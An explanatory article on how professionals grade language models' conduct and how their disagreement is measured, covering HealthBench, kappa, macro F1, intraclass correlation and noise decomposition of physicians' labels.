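# Expert disagreement and the grading of professional conduct in language models

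## How professionals grade a model's conduct and how their agreement is measured

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, ask professionals to grade what the models write. Physicians grade replies about symptoms and drugs, psychiatrists and therapists grade replies to people in distress, and lawyers grade replies about legal trouble. Developers use these grades to train new models and publish test results based on them. Competent professionals often disagree about the same reply, although both uses depend on their giving it similar grades. Researchers have begun to measure how much they disagree and to ask why.

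Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, interviewed three psychiatrists who had each graded 360 model replies. When grading whether a reply respected the model's limits, one gave high marks only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply made no claim to be therapy and pointed towards professional help. Both had used the same written instructions and attended the same 90-minute training session. Suppose a user writes that everything has felt flat and pointless for some weeks, and the model replies warmly and suggests seeing a doctor but doesn't mention that it is an AI. The first psychiatrist would probably give this reply a low mark and the second a high one.

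### Conduct and accuracy

These two psychiatrists disagree about the model's conduct, not about any medical fact. Conduct covers the model's tone, how it frames a problem, what it asks before answering, whether it refers the person to someone else, and how much it considers the person's interests beyond the literal request. It is separate from accuracy, which concerns whether the dose is right or whether the symptom suggests the illness. A reply can get every fact right and still be cold or overwhelm a frightened person with detail.

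The instructions in the psychiatrists' study separated correctness from conduct. They defined correctness as conformity with clinical evidence, professional experience, common sense and verifiable facts, and gave it its own five-point scale. Active listening, empathy, boundaries (how clearly the reply states the model's role and limits) and practical encouragement each had a separate five-point scale. In practice, correctness and conduct overlap. Sending someone to an emergency department is conduct, but whether it was the right thing to do depends on what the symptoms mean. The three psychiatrists agreed no better on correctness than on active listening, so expert disagreement is not limited to conduct.

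### HealthBench

Professionals usually grade against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. With a holistic rubric, the rater gives one overall mark. An analytic rubric has several dimensions, each with its own scale, like the eight scales the psychiatrists used. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no statements, so the rater decides only whether a reply does something, not how well.

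HealthBench, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries and released in 2025, uses atomic criteria. It has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric, and 48,562 criteria in total, each worth between −10 and +10 points. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the conversations simulate exchanges between a model and a layperson or clinician, and OpenAI produced them partly by synthetic generation and partly through people trying to make models fail.

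Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, includes a made-up example in which a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is scared of needles. The rubric awards 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for instructions on safe monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for leaving doses to her doctor. It deducts 8 for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. A model grader (a language model that judges another model's reply) receives the conversation and one criterion at a time, and returns "met" or "not met". The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. The example reply scores 22 out of 22. If it had ignored her fear of needles, it would have scored 16 out of 22, or 0.73, even though all its medical statements were correct.

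Each criterion has a tag for the quality it concerns, which HealthBench calls an axis. Completeness accounts for 39% of criteria and accuracy for 33%. Context awareness (picking up on the situation, asking for what is missing) has 16%, communication quality 8% and following instructions 4%. So roughly a quarter of the criteria sit on the two axes closest to conduct. The conversations themselves fall into seven themes:

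- global health, 21.9%
- responding under uncertainty, 21.4%
- communication suited to the user's expertise, 18.4%
- seeking context, 11.9%
- emergency referrals, 9.6%
- health data tasks, 9.5%
- depth of response, 7.2%

A criterion about facts can be checked against a source other than the rater. *Position* (2026), a paper on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, tried this for the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes this later test as 525 cases built on clinicians' own queries. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 were supported by a passage from an authoritative guideline, and only 28 contradicted one. A language model did most of the matching, with manual checks. Medical guidelines can't be used to check the other 150 criteria, which concerned things like formatting and asking for context, so those depend on the professionals' judgement.

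HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, each validated by more than one physician and general enough to recur across many conversations (3,671 of the 5,000). OpenAI used them to check its model grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its labels with those of physicians, who read model replies and marked each criterion met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), a reanalysis of the physicians' labels, reports 60,896 labels from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. Exactly two physicians labelled 94.1% of cases. Physicians chose "met" 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

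Physicians had agreed that the 34 "consensus" behaviours matter, but they still disagreed in more than a fifth of cases about whether a given reply showed them. The check covers only those 34 criteria, so it is an assumption that GPT-4.1 judges the other 48,000 or so equally well. When the two physicians assessing a case disagree, there is no majority to compare the grader with, so results depend on whether one compares it with each physician separately or with some combined verdict.

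### Raw agreement, kappa and macro F1

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same judgement. Take a hundred replies and one criterion:

| | Rater B: met | Rater B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: met | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The raters agree on 80 replies, so raw agreement is 0.80. But both say "met" most of the time, and two people with that habit would often coincide without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

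kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each grade. If two raters each say "met" in 80% of cases, they would agree by chance on "met" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and on "not met" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, a total of 0.68. If they actually agree in 80% of cases, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

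HealthBench and its successors use macro F1 instead. This method treats rater A's labels as correct and rater B's as predictions, then calculates an F1 score for "met" and another for "not met". F1 for "met" is the harmonic mean of the share of B's "met" labels that A also gave and the share of A's "met" labels that B also gave. Both shares are 70/80, so F1 is 0.875. For "not met" both are 10/20, so F1 is 0.50. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores, 0.69. Swapping the raters gives the same result, as *LiveMedBench* (2026) points out. Macro F1 is used because "met" is so common. A grader that answered "met" every time would match 77% of HealthBench's labels, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44 because its F1 for "not met" would be zero.

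Both measures are sensitive to how common each answer is, as three imaginary pairs of raters show. Each pair agrees on 80 replies in a hundred, and the 20 splits fall evenly in both directions:

| Both say "met" | Both say "not met" | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 70 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.44 |

Statisticians call the drop in kappa the kappa paradox. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn that, because of this paradox, kappas should be compared between studies only in broad terms. They suggest reporting two or more measures together.

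Macro F1 and kappa scores can look more different than they are. When both raters say "met" equally often, kappa is exactly twice macro F1 minus one. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, reports a macro F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.512 for two physicians judging the same 911 items. The first score seems comfortable and the second mediocre, but they give nearly the same information on different scales. A grader that says "met" at random, at the right overall rate, gets a macro F1 of about 0.50.

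Borgohain and Mariathas cite a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1's grades on HealthBench compared with physicians' grades. As a rough calculation, two physicians who each said "met" 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases would have a macro F1 of 0.68 with each other and a kappa of about 0.36. That F1 is within the range Borgohain and Mariathas give for physicians compared with each other, which runs from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. The kappa means that although the two physicians agree on more than three quarters of cases, their agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

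### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa is for two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of them, copes with missing ratings, and suits ordered scales, where a 1 against a 5 is a worse clash than a 4 against a 5. The formula is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

where observed disagreement is the average gap between ratings of the same reply, and expected disagreement is the gap one would find after shuffling all the ratings among all the replies. For the hundred replies in the first table alpha is 0.38, almost identical to kappa.

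The two measures give different results when one rater is stricter than the other, because alpha pools all the ratings before calculating the agreement expected by chance. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, alpha is close to −1, its worst value, even though the raters never rank any two replies in opposite order. A steady gap in strictness is enough to make alpha negative, so a negative value is weak evidence that raters rank replies differently. Jafari and colleagues got −0.203 for boundaries, the item behind the dispute over AI disclaimers, on which one psychiatrist was far stricter than another.

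For scores on a scale, many studies report the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the usual measure of reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters on the same reply)

Across all eight scales combined, the three psychiatrists had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.269. About 27% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the replies, and the rest came from the raters and from error.

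There are several versions of the ICC, and the choice matters. One describes a single rater, another the average of the whole panel, for which one divides the rater variance by the number of raters. Averaging lifts the psychiatrists' figure from 0.269 to 0.525. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged how models answered a user whose beliefs were becoming delusional. Their ICC for emotional support was 0.365 for one rater and 0.697 for the average of four. A reader who saw only the averaged figure would think the raters much more alike than they were. (The same raters did far better at judging whether the model had recognised the problem, with 0.820 for a single rater and an alpha of 0.761, so low agreement is not a fixed property of this kind of grading.)

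Another choice is between absolute agreement, where a strict rater's lower marks count as disagreement, and consistency, where only the pattern of marks across replies matters. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both. If consistency is higher, some raters are systematically stricter than others.

These agreement statistics cannot establish that the grades are correct, because three psychiatrists with the same blind spot could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Testing validity, or whether a score measures what it is meant to measure, requires a standard from outside the panel.

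### Why reliability falls when every reply is good

The variance between replies appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ICC formula, so the result depends on the replies as well as the raters. If the rater variance is 0.3 and the replies vary widely in quality, with a variance of 0.7, the ICC is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.70. If the models then improve until nearly all the replies are good and the variance between them is only 0.1, the ICC drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The raters disagree as much as before, but the lower ICC makes them look much less reliable. The same thing happens to kappa with yes-or-no criteria, as the bottom row of the table of rater pairs shows.

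In *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations*, Bobak, Barr and O'Malley (2018) analysed recordings of 311 consultations with human doctors. Two raters had scored how far the clinician shared the decision with the patient, including whether the clinician mentioned that there were options, went through the pros and cons, and asked what the patient preferred. The recordings came from three studies, and although the raters and the form were the same throughout, the intra-class correlation coefficients (ICCs) were 0.821, 0.295 and 0.644. Differences in how much the consultations varied may not fully explain this gap, because the statistical model also let rater variance differ between studies. Bobak, Barr and O'Malley also warn that pooling very different cases into one sample can raise the ICC without any improvement in the raters.

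The ICC's fall from 0.70 to 0.25 is probably steeper than it would be on a real scale with a top and a bottom. Bobak and colleagues expect raters to differ less near the ends of such a scale than in the middle, so rater variance should shrink as replies approach full marks. If rater variance fell from 0.3 to 0.1 in the example, the ICC would be 0.50 rather than 0.25.

Scores on current tests do bunch near the top. On the 34 consensus criteria, seven older models for which OpenAI published results all scored between 82.6% and 92.8%, while on the full HealthBench they ranged from 32.0% to 59.8%. These are averages for whole models, and single replies vary more, but a study that used only strong models' replies to easy criteria could get a low ICC even if raters agreed closely. It is therefore sensible to report the gap between raters in scale points alongside the ICC. The ratings in the psychiatrists'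 study had an ICC of 0.269, but their average deviation was around half a point on a five-point scale, which most readers will find less alarming.

### What "fair" and "good" mean

Researchers usually translate these numbers into words using published lists of cut-offs. Jafari and colleagues use one in which an ICC below 0.40 is "poor", 0.40 to 0.59 is "fair", 0.60 to 0.74 is "good" and anything higher is "excellent". Bobak and colleagues cite another in which an ICC below 0.5 is "poor" and 0.5 to 0.75 is "moderate". The ICC of 0.70 in the example above is therefore "good" on the first list but "moderate" on the second.

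Kappa has the same problem. The most popular scale, from the statisticians Landis and Koch, calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons classify shoulder fractures, uses this scale but calls its categories "arbitrary". *A Test of Reliability*, a study of diagnosis by cranial rhythm, calls 0.40 to 0.59 "weak". The Japanese physicians' kappa of 0.512 could therefore be called either "moderate" or "weak".

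The cut-offs are not based on any calculation, and none of the lists accounts for how varied the replies were or what the grades are for. Liljequist and colleagues say that whether an ICC is good enough should depend on the intended use. A single-rater ICC of 0.4 may be high enough for comparing two models over thousands of replies, where much of the disagreement between raters averages out. It would be too low to rely on one psychiatrist's judgement of whether a particular reply to a suicidal user was safe.

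## What expert disagreement limits and what it does not

Researchers often describe expert disagreement as a ceiling on what models can achieve. Borgohain and Mariathas, for example, write that physician disagreement "sets a structural ceiling on performance". People use the word "ceiling" for several claims, not all of which are true. Disagreement does limit how well any grader can match a single rater, and the limit is easy to calculate. But a grader can sometimes match a rater better than the raters match each other. Neither point implies that disagreement limits how well a model can treat the person who asked it for help.

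### How closely a grader can match one physician

Suppose a share p of all the physicians who might have judged a case would mark the criterion as met. Two physicians chosen at random agree if both say "met" or both say "not met", which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model grader compared with a randomly chosen physician agrees most often if it always gives the majority's answer, and the probability of agreement is then p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

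| Physicians who would say "met" | Two physicians agree | Best grader agrees with one physician |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Unless the physicians are unanimous or evenly divided, the best grader does better than a second physician would, because it always takes the majority view and a second physician sometimes doesn't. A grader can therefore agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other.

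A real test has thousands of cases that split in different ways, and researchers usually know only the average agreement, A. The best average match with one rater then lies between

A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The lower figure follows from the table, where the best grader never does worse than a second physician. The upper figure comes from setting p² + (1 − p)² equal to A and solving for the larger share. It applies when every case has the same level of agreement. Mixing easy and hard cases lowers the best match because, as agreement increases from 50%, the match rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

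HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so A is about 77.5%, and the best possible grader would match a random physician between 77.5% and 87.1% of the time. The figure is 77.5% if physicians split evenly on 45% of cases and are unanimous on the other 55%, because the grader then matches on all of the unanimous cases and half of the rest (55% + 22.5%). It is 87.1% if every case splits physicians about 87 to 13 and the grader always sides with the majority.

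In the first situation, nearly half of the judgements are equally likely to go either way, and no grader can do better than a second physician. In the second, every case has a clear majority answer, and each physician occasionally departs from it. Two labels per case are too few to distinguish these situations, and most HealthBench cases have only two.

*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) models the first situation by assuming that raters always agree on easy items and flip a coin on hard ones. If that were true of HealthBench, where the two physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, they would have agreed by chance on about another 22.5%, which is 29% of the cases on which they agreed. In the paper's example, two people label 1,000 items and agree on 900. At 95% confidence, up to 125 of those 900 agreements could be due to coin flips. Two equally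 good algorithms tested on the 900 items could then differ by as many as 35 answers marked correct, by chance alone.

Using more raters greatly reduces the share of agreements that are due to luck. If five people are unanimous on only 660 of 1,000 items, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimate that at most 5% of those 660 agreements are lucky, even though the kappa for the whole set would be around 0.64, which many researchers consider too low. They admit that the coin-flip model is a simplification, but they support it with a study of metaphors in which people withdrew some of their own labels when asked to look again four to eight weeks later.

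The limit applies to a grader that doesn't know whose judgement it has to match. A grader with that information could do better by learning each rater's habits, such as one psychiatrist's insistence on an AI disclaimer.

### Scores on a scale

A similar limit applies to marks on a scale. Treat each mark as the reply's true score plus the rater's error, where the true score is the average mark that all possible raters would give. If V is the variance of the true scores and E the variance of the errors, the single-rater ICC is V / (V + E), which is also the correlation to expect between two raters. A perfect grader gives the true score every time. Its correlation with one rater is

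V / √(V × (V + E)) = √(V / (V + E)) = √ICC

A perfect grader's expected correlation with a single rater is the square root of the ICC. This is higher than the ICC itself because only one side of the comparison contains error. At the psychiatrists' ICC of 0.27, a perfect grader would correlate with one psychiatrist at only 0.52, which a reader who didn't know the rule might take as a sign of a mediocre grader. The rule requires each rater's errors to be independent of the other raters' errors, which matters a lot later on.

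Averaging several raters cancels part of the error. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

An old study of law exams shows how much difference this makes. Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, had the same one-hour essay question included in the final Contracts exam at 16 law schools. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and every professor then graded the whole set of 80 on a five-point scale. The ICC was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of them all. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade legal answers, counts 17 professors. With 17 raters and an ICC of 0.58, the formula gives 9.86 / 10.28 = 0.96. (Researchers normally work out the reliability of an average from the same variances, so this illustrates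 the formula more than it tests it.)

Developers can solve the formula for the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability. At an ICC of 0.27, a reliability of 0.80 requires about 11 raters per reply.

A correlation with human grades means little unless the reader knows how many people's grades were averaged. The highest correlation a grader could expect is √0.58 = 0.76 with one law professor's grades and √0.96 = 0.98 with the average of all 17 professors' grades. A correlation of 0.75 would therefore be close to the maximum for one professor but well below it for the average. Nagl finds that studies of automatic legal grading measure agreement against different references and rarely report how well the human graders agree. They need to report this because human graders can differ widely. On one German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts, and the highest and lowest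 grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

Whether the average of conflicting standards means anything is a separate question, since the formula treats every departure from the average as error.

### Graders that beat the raters

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test the false claim that a model cannot agree with raters more than the raters agree with each other. They created two artificial raters that gave yes-or-no labels at random, with a probability that depended on one feature of the item. Each rater labelled half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model was trained on the combined labels. The model and both raters then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the raters was 0.67, while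 the raters' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16.

The model won for the reason the table above suggests. It had learned the more probable label for each item and always gave it, whereas the raters sometimes gave the less probable one.

Richie and colleagues then tested the model under harder conditions. They gave the raters different thresholds for saying yes, made them more consistent, hid from the model one of the features the raters used, and added random noise to the model's answers. The model lost to the raters in eight of 54 combinations of these settings. In all eight it was missing a feature that the raters could see, and in seven its answers were also noisy. In the eighth, the model's answers had no added noise, but the raters were very consistent, shared the same threshold, and relied heavily on the hidden feature. Giving the raters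 different thresholds actually increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other.

For grading conduct, the most relevant condition seems to be that the grader misses a feature experts can see. A psychiatrist may notice something in a user's message that a model grader doesn't detect, and if psychiatrists agree on it, the grader will perform worse than they do, however consistent it is.

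Real systems have also scored higher than the level of agreement between their human raters. Richie and colleagues report that in 2017 Boguslav and Cohen found 20 such systems in six papers, on tasks ranging from finding medical terms in clinical notes to detecting deception. Boguslav and Cohen also searched for evidence that agreement between raters is an upper limit on system performance, with help from a professional literature search service, and found none. Richie and colleagues suspect that the belief survived partly because older models usually did fall short of human agreement, and partly because it makes researchers' systems look better than they are.

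More recently, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) had ten models vote on whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. The models' combined verdict had a kappa of 0.81 (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.92) with the majority vote of seven physicians, compared with 0.67 (0.49 to 0.83) for a single physician. The intervals overlap, and checking whether a summary contains a fact is a much narrower task than judging conduct.

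### "As well as doctors agree with each other"

Developers often defend a model grader by showing that it agrees with professionals about as well as the professionals agree with each other. How much this proves depends on how agreement is measured and on who is compared with whom.

A grader that always answers "met" agrees with HealthBench's physicians about as often as they agree with each other, so it would pass a test of raw agreement. It would fail on macro F1, where GPT-4.1 scores 0.709, slightly above the rough estimate of 0.68 for two physicians. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4.1 bases its grades on the replies and applies the criteria roughly as physicians do.

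Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 reflects the physicians' disagreement more than any weakness in the model. The disagreement rate alone can't establish this, because the best possible score also depends on how the disagreement is spread across cases. Suppose physicians split 75 to 25 in favour of "met" on 60% of cases and are unanimous on the rest. The best possible macro F1 would then be about 0.71, so GPT-4.1 would have no room left to improve. If physicians instead split 87 to 13 on every case, the best possible score would be about 0.78. Both situations fit HealthBench's published rates of "met" labels and of disagreement.

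*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in models, makes a cleaner comparison. Six people judged whether model replies broke their assigned rule. Each person judged 30 replies, and two people judged each reply. The model grader's kappa with individual people was 0.71, and the people's kappa with each other was 0.76. Both figures compare one rater with one other, so they can be compared directly.

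The comparison in MedHELM, a collection of medical tests for language models, is less even. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) had three models score each reply for accuracy, completeness and clarity, then averaged the nine scores. Twenty clinicians rated 56 of the replies on the same qualities, with at least two clinicians per reply. The ICC was 0.47 between the model jury and the clinicians, and 0.43 between clinicians. Bedi and colleagues concluded that the jury was a valid stand-in for clinicians. In the version published in *Nature Medicine*, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), they acknowledge that 0.47 may look modest but present it as matching the level of agreement among human evaluators.

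The comparison favored the jury, though. Bedi and colleagues compared its ratings with the average rating from the clinicians who scored each reply, but compared the clinicians with each other individually. An average contains less error than a single rating, so ratings that track the clinicians' at all will agree better with the average than with a single clinician's.

Their figures allow a rough correction. Both ICCs describe the average of two raters, so by the Spearman–Brown formula the clinicians' 0.43 corresponds to about 0.27 for a single clinician. Given that value, comparing a further clinician with the average of two colleagues would produce an expected ICC of about 0.51 on MedHELM's scale, higher than the jury's 0.47. The jury's confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the difference is far too small to show that clinicians are better, but the jury no longer appears to outperform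 them.

The same results give another reason for doubt. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar a text is to a reference answer, had an ICC of 0.44 with the clinicians, so it also outscored them, yet hardly anyone would let it replace a clinician. The results also differed greatly between tasks, which the combined figure does not show. On answers to patients' questions, BERTScore reached 0.67, the jury 0.63 and the clinicians 0.52. On clinical notes, the jury reached only 0.31 and the clinicians 0.46.

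He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined the same problem with larger panels, using three sets of human ratings of code, code summaries and notes describing code changes. To correct for it, they held out each human rater in turn and compared that person with the median of the others, so that humans and model faced a similar target. Nine students who rated the readability of code had an alpha of 0.23 with each other. Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median, which made it seem better than the students, but a held-out student had an alpha of 0.40 with the median of the others. In all nine comparisons on complete sets of ratings, the model that the original researchers had reported as best scored below the held-out human, although the gap in the readability test could have been due to chance. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8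 and GPT-5.5, did not do consistently better.

He and colleagues also found a bias in testing graders on contested cases, an approach that Borgohain and Mariathas recommend exploring for HealthBench. On code summaries where all three raters had given different marks for content, GPT-4-turbo agreed moderately with the median mark, while the humans' agreement with each other was close to zero. When He and colleagues put a human in the model's place and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed, the human had a lead of about the same size, so the model's lead is not evidence of superhuman grading. Selecting cases on which certain raters disagree makes those raters look bad next to anyone who played no part in the selection.

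On some kinds of question, model graders agree with people less than people agree with each other. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. For answer quality, the correlation between models and people was 88% of the correlation among the people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66%. Both correlations compare pairs of raters, so the shortfall doesn't arise because one side had a harder target.

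### Errors that raters and graders share

Every test of this kind uses the raters as the standard, so a grader that makes the same mistakes as the raters will pass. Adding raters doesn't help, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person.

The average of the law professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96, but Klein and Hart found that it also correlated at 0.56 with the length of the answer and at 0.25 with the quality of the handwriting. A prediction based only on the answer's length and the student's law school admission test score, without anyone reading the essay, correlated with the average at 0.68. By the formulas above, one professor's grades should correlate with the average of the others at about 0.75, which is only somewhat higher.

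Some of this influence is legitimate, since longer answers may cover more of the legal issues and better students may write better essays. The influence of handwriting is harder to defend. Typing out the essays before grading would have removed it, but recruiting another 17 professors would not have.

Nagl cites evidence that human graders give higher marks to longer legal answers and that model graders also favour long answers. This shared preference raises the measured agreement between model and human graders even when length does not make a reply better. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describe the general effect, citing work by Reidsma and Carletta. Comparing a classifier with human labels tends to make it look worse than it is when the human errors are random, and better than it is when the classifier overuses the same label as the human.

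Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that a model's agreement with the human majority is a lower bound on its true accuracy, but only if, when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to repeat the majority's answer. For a yes-or-no criterion, the model must therefore be right at least half the time when the majority is wrong. A model that learned from human judgements what a good reply is could easily fail this condition, and one can't tell from the labels alone whether it does.

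### What follows for the model's replies

The 87.1% limit for HealthBench holds for any fixed set of answers. If every case has a correct answer, it therefore holds for the correct answers too, which means that the average physician is right at most 87.1% of the time. Xu and colleagues reach a similar limit by another route. Two raters who are both right must agree, so unless one rater's being right makes the other less likely to be right, the average rater's accuracy can't exceed the square root of their agreement. For HealthBench that is √0.775, or 88%. (Their bound is a little looser because it also covers tasks with more than two possible answers.)

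These are limits on the physicians' accuracy. A model grader could still be right every time, although its measured agreement with the physicians would be at most 87%.

We can infer even less from them about the model that writes the replies, whose task isn't to predict anyone's labels. The physicians disagreed about particular replies, and a better reply might have satisfied all of them. For example, the two psychiatrists who disagreed about AI disclaimers would probably both give high marks to a reply that included a disclaimer and met the more lenient psychiatrist's conditions.

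Sometimes no reply can satisfy every rater. If one physician wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, the average mark cannot reach the maximum. This disagreement limits how many raters a reply can please, but to conclude that it also limits how good the reply can be, one would have to show that the raters' approval is what makes a reply good.

Disagreement makes training harder because developers need more labels to average it out. Simulations by Richie and colleagues suggest that collecting more labels mostly solves this problem, since their model learned from inconsistent raters and ended up more consistent than they were. Shared errors are the more serious limit on conduct. If physicians and model graders all give higher grades to longer replies, a developer who trains on those grades will get longer replies, and the agreement statistics will still be high.

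## Where the disagreement in HealthBench comes from

Collecting more labels averages out some kinds of disagreement but only measures others more precisely. If a physician grades a reply harshly at the end of a long shift, colleagues' labels will dilute the effect. If half of all physicians think a reply about chest pain must open with advice to call an ambulance, another hundred labels will still split about evenly. A rough estimate from HealthBench's data is that very little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. The data don't show how much of the rest would recur if each physician graded the same replies again.

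### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein named these kinds of variation in their 2021 book *Noise*. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defines noise as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments". Bias, by contrast, is the average error, such as a shared preference for long replies.

*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) uses the book's categories to review 14 studies of doctors' decisions. Level noise is variation in how strict people are on average, as when one physician marks 85% of criteria as met and another 70%. Pattern noise is variation in how people react to particular cases. Two physicians may be equally strict overall, while one is stricter about replies on drugs and the other about replies that might frighten someone.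 Occasion noise is a person's own inconsistency, caused by tiredness, hurry or what they happened to notice that day.

Kahneman and his co-authors count occasion noise as part of pattern noise. The other part is stable pattern noise, which would reappear if the physician saw the case again. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the formula for the total, which the book calls system noise:

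system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The terms are squared because variances add up and standard deviations don't.

Sibony's example of unwanted variation is two doctors who give a patient different diagnoses, so at least one must be wrong. When two physicians disagree about whether a reply was reassuring enough, it is less obvious that either has made a mistake. The three categories still describe where the variation comes from, whether or not it is unwanted.

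### The published breakdown

Borgohain and Mariathas applied these categories to the physicians' labels in HealthBench. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then fitted a statistical model that predicts each label from an overall average and separate adjustments for the physician and the criterion. The residual is the part of each label that the model doesn't predict.

| Source | Variance | Share |
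|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |
| Total | 0.1807 | 100% |

A typical physician says "met" about 7 percentage points more or less often than average (a standard deviation of about 0.07). Criteria vary more, by about 17 points, because some are easier to satisfy. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with unusual grading habits. Removing their labels lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

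They treat the 2.4% as level noise and the 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise combined. They also compare the 81.8% with an older finding that about 80% of the error variance in medical students' test results came from individual items. This reading attributes too much of the variation in HealthBench's labels, more than four fifths, to physicians reacting differently to particular cases.

### What the residual contains

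The model has no term for the case being graded. Suppose one reply tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance and another suggests an antacid, and two physicians both mark the first "met" and the second "not met". They agree completely, but the labels still vary between the two replies. Since neither the physician nor the criterion accounts for this variation, the model puts it in the residual, along with the real disagreements.

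The published figures are enough to separate the two, at least roughly. For yes-or-no labels, the variance between physicians judging the same case is half the rate at which they disagree. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which gives a variance of about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Subtracting the physician and criterion shares leaves this:

| Source | Share of all variance |
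|---|---|
| Criterion | 16% |
| Real differences between cases | 22% |
| Physicians' general strictness (level noise) | 2% |
| Physicians' reactions to particular cases, and inconsistency (pattern noise) | 60% |

Borgohain and Mariathas do not report this division. It is a rough calculation from their figures that treats every case as having two labels, but it can be checked against how often physicians disagree. If the whole residual were disagreement, two physicians would disagree on about 30% of cases, but they actually disagree on 22.5%. The criterion and the case together account for 38% of the variance, which is close to the chance-corrected agreement of about 0.36 that a 22.5% disagreement rate implies.

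So a little over a quarter of the residual comes from physicians agreeing that some replies do what a criterion asks and others don't. Borgohain and Mariathas nearly make this point when they suggest that the residual is large because of interactions between criteria and replies. But the physicians were asked to judge whether a particular reply meets a particular criterion, and a good test should produce different answers for different replies.

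The missing term also leads to a misleading comparison. Borgohain and Mariathas note that the ICC between clinicians in MedHELM, 0.43, is much higher than their 2.4%. But the MedHELM figure measures reliability, which should be high, while the 2.4% is the share of variance that comes from the physicians' strictness, which should be low. HealthBench's counterpart to the MedHELM figure is about 0.38 for a single physician, whereas 0.43 is for the average of two clinicians.

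The main conclusion still holds after the correction. Nearly all of the disagreement is about particular cases. Level noise makes up only about 4% of it, so recalibrating strict and lenient physicians would hardly reduce the disagreement.

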